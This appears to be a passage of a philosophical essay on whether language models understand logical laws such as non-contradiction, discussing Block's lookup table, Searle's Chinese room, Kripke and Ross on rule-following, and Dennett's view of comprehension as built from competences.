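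One objection is that nobody could build Block's machine, which by his own rough estimate would need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a conceptual claim, that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly. Someone could amend the claim to exclude systems that rely on such an enormous search, but that would concede Block's point that intelligence depends on internal processing.

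The boldest reply is to accept that the machine has a mind, and Pelczar defends a version of this view in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*. He describes a computer that takes over the brain's connections to a human body. It looks up each pattern of sensory signals in a vast set of spreadsheets and sends the body the response listed there. Pelczar holds that any system that relates inputs to outputs as a human brain does has the same mental properties, whatever happens in between. He acknowledges that most functionalists, who define mental states by what they do, think the internal organisation matters too.

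The law of non-contradiction is a good test of this reply. Block's machine stores the objections to "locked and not locked" and "shut and not shut" as separate entries, so a programmer's mistake in one would leave the other correct. The machine contains instances of the law but nothing that corresponds to the law itself, which makes it hard to believe that the machine understands the law.

### Is a trained network like the table?

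Language models are not lookup tables in Block's sense. Millière and Buckner point out that the models memorise some passages word for word, but that their capacity to memorise is limited and they produce text that was not in their training data. A network with a trillion parameters stores what it has learned in those parameters, which could hold at most a tiny fraction of Block's table.

A subtler worry is that a network might fill in the gaps between memorised examples without having a general method. Millière and Buckner make this more precise using a distinction from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Some computations depend on the particular content, such as continuing "Curiosity killed the" with "cat". Others, such as modus ponens, work the same way whatever the content. Every step in Block's machine depends on the particular content.

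Networks seem to use both shallow shortcuts and general methods. Millière and Buckner describe a transformer that learned to track the values of variables in small computer programs. It began with shortcuts and later developed a method that did not depend on which variables or values appeared. In language models trained on ordinary text, researchers have found a general circuit for syllogisms, but the models' knowledge of the world can override it when a valid conclusion is unbelievable.

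Othello-GPT, a transformer trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello, is an intermediate case. Researchers could read the position of the pieces from its activations, and when they altered this internal board, the network produced moves that were legal on the altered board. Later work suggested that the network computed the position using a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules, rather than a single consistent method.

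Block's argument does not settle whether a bag of heuristics can understand anything. He wrote that his machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, but admitted that he could not say much about what that richness is. His example still helps interpret a perfect score. A table big enough to answer every question would not fit into any real computer, so a real system that handled an unlimited variety of new cases would have to be doing something more general than looking up answers.

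### Searle's Chinese room

In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) argued that running a program, however rich its processing, is not enough for understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and the rules tell him which characters to pass back, going only by their shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle reasoned that a computer running a program is in the same position, because it also only manipulates symbols by their form.

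Suppose someone passes in a note that says, in Chinese, that the door is locked and not locked. Following the rules, Searle hands back characters that mean this is impossible. He understands the law of non-contradiction in English, but he doesn't use that understanding to answer, because he doesn't know that the note contains a contradiction.

The best-known answer to Searle's Chinese room argument is the systems reply. On this view, Searle is only one part of the room, like the processor in a computer, and the understanding might belong to the whole system, including the rule book and his notes. Nobody expects a single neuron to understand Chinese either. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

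But Searle's own ignorance of Chinese may not settle the question either. One computer can simulate another, and a document may be open on the simulated machine without being open in any program on the host. Similarly, the memorised rules might support an understanding of Chinese that the English-speaking Searle can't access. The idea is strange but not obviously wrong. It means Searle hasn't proved that the system understands nothing, but it gives no reason to think that the system does understand.

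His underlying question was how symbols come to be about anything. A person who tried to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary would only go from one set of characters to another, and a model trained on text seems to be in a similar position. Millière and Buckner survey several answers. Some philosophers hold that a name refers to a thing through a chain of earlier uses back to whoever named it, so a model's words could inherit their reference from human writers. Emma Borg (2025) accepts this for a model's sentences but denies that the model has the "original intentionality" that conscious understanding would need. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière (2025) go further and argue that training on human preferences can give a model's internal states the function of representing the world, even if the model has no body or camera, because the training selects those states for producing factually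 accurate answers.

"Not" may be an easier word for a machine than "door" because it doesn't refer to an object. If its meaning lies in the inferences people make with it, a system that works only with symbols could have everything it needs. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill defended language models along these lines in 2022, observing that "perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machines exist. Millière and Buckner reply that the statistical relations a network learns may only simulate inferential ones, because they lack normative force. A person who accepts both "locked" and "not locked" has made a mistake, but the same response from a network may just be an improbable output.

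### Plus, quus and "quot"

James Ross argued that no physical system can perform a logical operation at all. His argument relies on an example of Kripke's, which Feser (2013), in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, explains in detail. Imagine that you have never added numbers as large as 57, and somebody asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant "quus", where

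x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

If you meant the sceptic's rule by "plus", you should have answered 5. All your earlier sums fit both rules, so they cannot prove the sceptic wrong. Remembering that you told yourself "I mean plus" doesn't help either, because the sceptic will ask what you meant by "plus" at the time. The example doesn't depend on the number 57, because everyone has some number beyond which they have never calculated.

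Ross (1992) argued in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* that a machine such as a calculator only simulates adding, and "adds the way puppets walk". Everything a calculator ever displays fits addition, but it also fits a rule that would give different answers only after the calculator has worn out. Ross concluded that the calculator follows neither rule.

The same can be done with negation. Let "quot p" have the opposite truth value to p if p is less than a trillion letters long, and the same truth value as p otherwise. No current model could read a sentence that long, so all its answers about "not" also fit "quot". But "quot" violates the law of non-contradiction, because if p is a true sentence of two trillion letters, "p and quot p" is also true. So if Ross is right, no physical fact about a model makes it follow a rule that forbids all contradictions rather than one that permits some very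 long ones.

Ross thought that human reasoning is different. Modus ponens is valid because it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion in any possible case, so a person who really reasons by it must be doing something that already covers every case. Feser, following Peter Dillard, sets out the argument like this:

1. All formal thinking is determinate.
2. No physical process is determinate.
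3. So no formal thinking is a physical process.

The second premise looks doubtful once we consider how a device works as well as what it displays. An electronic inverter, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, has no part that counts letters, and a device for "quot" would need one. But Kripke noted that a physical object can be an imperfect version of many programs. If an inverter overheated after a trillion steps and began to pass signals through unchanged, it could be a broken device for "not" or a working device for "quot". Many philosophers would say that its function determines which it is, and that a trained network gets its functions from its training. But the training examples were finite too, so they also fit "quot", and these philosophers need a further principle to rule it out, such as a preference for simpler rules.

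Dillard criticised Ross in 2011, especially for his use of Kripke. Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about what even people mean by "plus". If that is right, it casts as much doubt on the first premise as the second premise is meant to cast on computers. Also, being unable to tell which of two rules a device follows does not prove that it follows neither. Ross insisted that the indeterminacy was real and not merely a limit on what we can know.

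Feser answers that Kripke shows only that behaviour, sensations and mental images cannot fix what somebody means. In the tradition of Aristotle and Aquinas, to which Ross belonged, sensations and images are bodily, and grasping a concept is different from having either. A person's mental picture of a figure with 1,000 sides is much like their picture of one with 10,000, yet they can easily think of one and not the other. This explains why Kripke's examples need not worry Ross, but not how an immaterial intellect can mean plus when nothing physical can.

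The argument applies to neurons as much as to transistors. Ross and Feser accept this and conclude that human thought is partly immaterial. Feser (2017), in *In a combox*, adds that the intellect normally needs sensation and imagination, which are bodily, so their view is compatible with the fact that brain injuries can impair thinking. But anyone who believes brains do our reasoning has to reject one of the two premises, and then the argument no longer works against computers. If a process in a brain can be determinate, perhaps a process in a computer can be too. If formal thinking doesn't have to be determinate, the argument can't rule it out in computers on the grounds that their processes aren't determinate.

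Ross thought rejecting the first premise would be ruinous. He argued that anyone who says people only simulate adding must know what adding is, and that thinking of addition rather than quus is already a determinate thought. One could reply that human thought is definite enough to exclude every rule anyone has a reason to consider, but not every possible variant of quus. This would not have satisfied Ross, because a form of reasoning that fails in even one possible case is invalid.

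### Does insight require experience?

If the "seeing" in BonJour's rational insight is a conscious experience, a system without experiences cannot have it, even if its reasoning is perfect.

Philosophers disagree about whether thinking has a phenomenal character, as pains and colours do. There is something it is like to feel a pain or see a colour. In *The Phenomenology of Cognition*, Pitt challenges what he reports is a common assumption among analytic philosophers, that there is nothing it is like to have a belief or a doubt. The sentence "it isn't true that the door isn't unlocked" illustrates his side of the debate. Many readers need a moment to work out that the door is unlocked. When they do, something in their experience seems to change, although the words look the same.

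The other side can agree that something changes but say that it is only what accompanies the thought. The reader may now picture an open bolt, silently say "so it's unlocked", or feel slightly relieved. They doubt that any experience of thinking would remain without such images, words and feelings. Introspection is a poor way to settle this, because people on the two sides look inward and report different things.

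Even if thoughts have a feel of their own, that feel may not be what makes a thought an insight. People who accept the invalid argument about cigarettes and addictive products probably feel that its conclusion follows. Kripke's sceptic raises a further problem, since a feeling at one moment doesn't determine what to say about sentences of every length. But there is also a case for the opposite view, because a system without experience might calculate that the law of non-contradiction holds without it ever *seeming* true to anyone, as when a computer prints a proof that nobody reads.

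According to Millière and Buckner, philosophers and cognitive scientists increasingly agree that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Some think consciousness depends on living, metabolising bodies. Block now leans towards this view, and Pelczar quotes his remark that the only systems we are sure are sentient rely on electrochemical signals. Others think a computer could be conscious but that transformers lack necessary features, such as feedback loops and a "global workspace" that shares information among a system's parts. David Chalmers has suggested that engineers could add such features within about a decade.

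If understanding a logical law requires conscious insight, current models probably don't understand any. But that requirement would also mean that people understand "not" only in the rare moments when they reflect on it, which seems odd.

### Comprehension made of competences

Daniel Dennett, a former student of Ryle's, rejected the assumption behind all these arguments, that comprehension is something more than a sufficiently rich set of abilities. He held that comprehension is made up of competences that do not themselves comprehend anything, and that it comes in degrees.

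The inverter, a very simple example of competence, follows the truth table for "not" perfectly but understands nothing. Engineers could add components that store reports about doors, compare them, ask for more information when two reports conflict, explain the conflict to a user, and change their own methods after a mistake. Picking one of these additions as the point at which understanding begins would be arbitrary. Dennett would say that there is no such point, and that the same is true of a brain, since a person can know what "not" means although no single neuron does.

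Cohn-Gordon, in *GPT's Very Inhuman Mind*, uses Ryle and Dennett to defend early versions of ChatGPT against the charge that they lacked "true understanding". Ryle imagined a visitor who is shown the colleges and departments of Oxford and then asks where the university is. Biologists once made a similar mistake when they looked for a life force in addition to the workings of the body. Cohn-Gordon thinks critics who look for understanding in addition to intelligent behaviour are repeating it. He also borrows Dennett's word "deepity", for a claim that seems profound because it can be read as either a trivial truth or an exciting falsehood. His example is the claim that language models are "stochastic parrots", which is trivially true if it means that they choose words according to probabilities, but false if it means that they can answer only questions they have seen before.

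Block's machine is a problem for anyone who identifies understanding with intelligent behaviour alone. It is less of a problem for Dennett's account, because the machine can only find matching strings and lacks the many other competences that would make up comprehension. A person could therefore agree with Block that the internal process matters and with Dennett that comprehension requires nothing beyond the right process.

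The comparison with the life force is more open to question. Once biologists had explained growth, reproduction and metabolism, there was nothing left for a life force to explain. Searle and others would say consciousness and meaning are different, because an explanation of everything a system does still seems to leave them out. Dennett thought this was an illusion, but calling the search for understanding a category mistake does not prove that it is one.

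### One phrase, two conclusions

Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for abilities like the inverter's. Critics of language models can use it to contrast people with the models, which they say are very good with words but don't understand them. For Dennett, though, it describes the parts of every system that understands, including people, so showing that a model's parts lack comprehension doesn't show that the whole model lacks it. Comprehension is made of simpler competences, and a particular model may not have enough of them.

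In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Unmasking the Fake Minds of Large Language Models*, Jacob Browning, a philosopher at Baruch College, accepts that the models understand language in a loose sense but denies that they know what they are talking about. He compares them with crows that drop pebbles into water to bring food within reach. Some of these crows can use the same principle in other situations, but the rest have competence without comprehension.

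Browning takes his standard from Kant, who asked how thoughts can be about the world. He sets out four requirements: logical competence, rational and purposeful behaviour, a grasp of an objective world that makes claims true or false, and a unified self that takes responsibility for what it claims. He thinks language models fail all four. For instance, when researchers in 2022 asked a model how to get a couch onto a roof without stairs or a pulley, its suggestions included inflating the couch.

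Much of this evidence consists of mistakes, so it would not count against a model that passed every test. GPT-5.4 already makes very few mistakes on plain negation, which weakens the case that models fail the first requirement, though a good score doesn't prove that a model has what the podcast calls an "underlying logical engine". Even perfect performance would not show that a model meets the fourth requirement. A person who says that a door is locked can be held to it tomorrow, whereas a model may answer thousands of people at once in conversations that have no access to each other. Browning's demand for a self resembles Boghossian's reason for excluding machines, which is that nobody holds them responsible for their reasoning.

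Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025), whose argument Millière and Buckner summarise, are more willing to attribute minds to chatbots. They start from the observation that chatbots answer questions. If that is literally true, they argue, chatbots must also have the beliefs and intentions that make answering intelligible, because mental states come as a package. Browning would object to the first step. He thinks people can't help seeing minds in anything that behaves in a complicated way, and mentions a 1940s experiment in which simple moving shapes led viewers to talk about what the shapes wanted.

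Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang (2025) argue that language models cannot think about the world outside language. At best, a model could draw conclusions about bananas from facts about the word "banana", and such inferences would be too irrational to count as thinking. Millière and Buckner question this because, as Mollo and Millière argue, a model may represent things as well as words. They also note that Stoljar and Zhang's argument does not rule out that models think about words alone. If so, a model might understand that one sentence is the negation of another without understanding what would make either true. It would then understand only part of the law of non-contradiction, because the law is about truth.

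Chalmers (2025) proposes looking inside models for "generalized propositional attitudes", states that resemble beliefs and desires but need not share every feature of the human kind. Millière and Buckner also call for close attention to internal mechanisms. They think the case that language models reason is tenuous if reasoning must meet a standard as demanding as the taking condition. If reasoning requires only orderly transitions between structured representations, they find growing evidence that transformers can do this "in principle, if not in practice".
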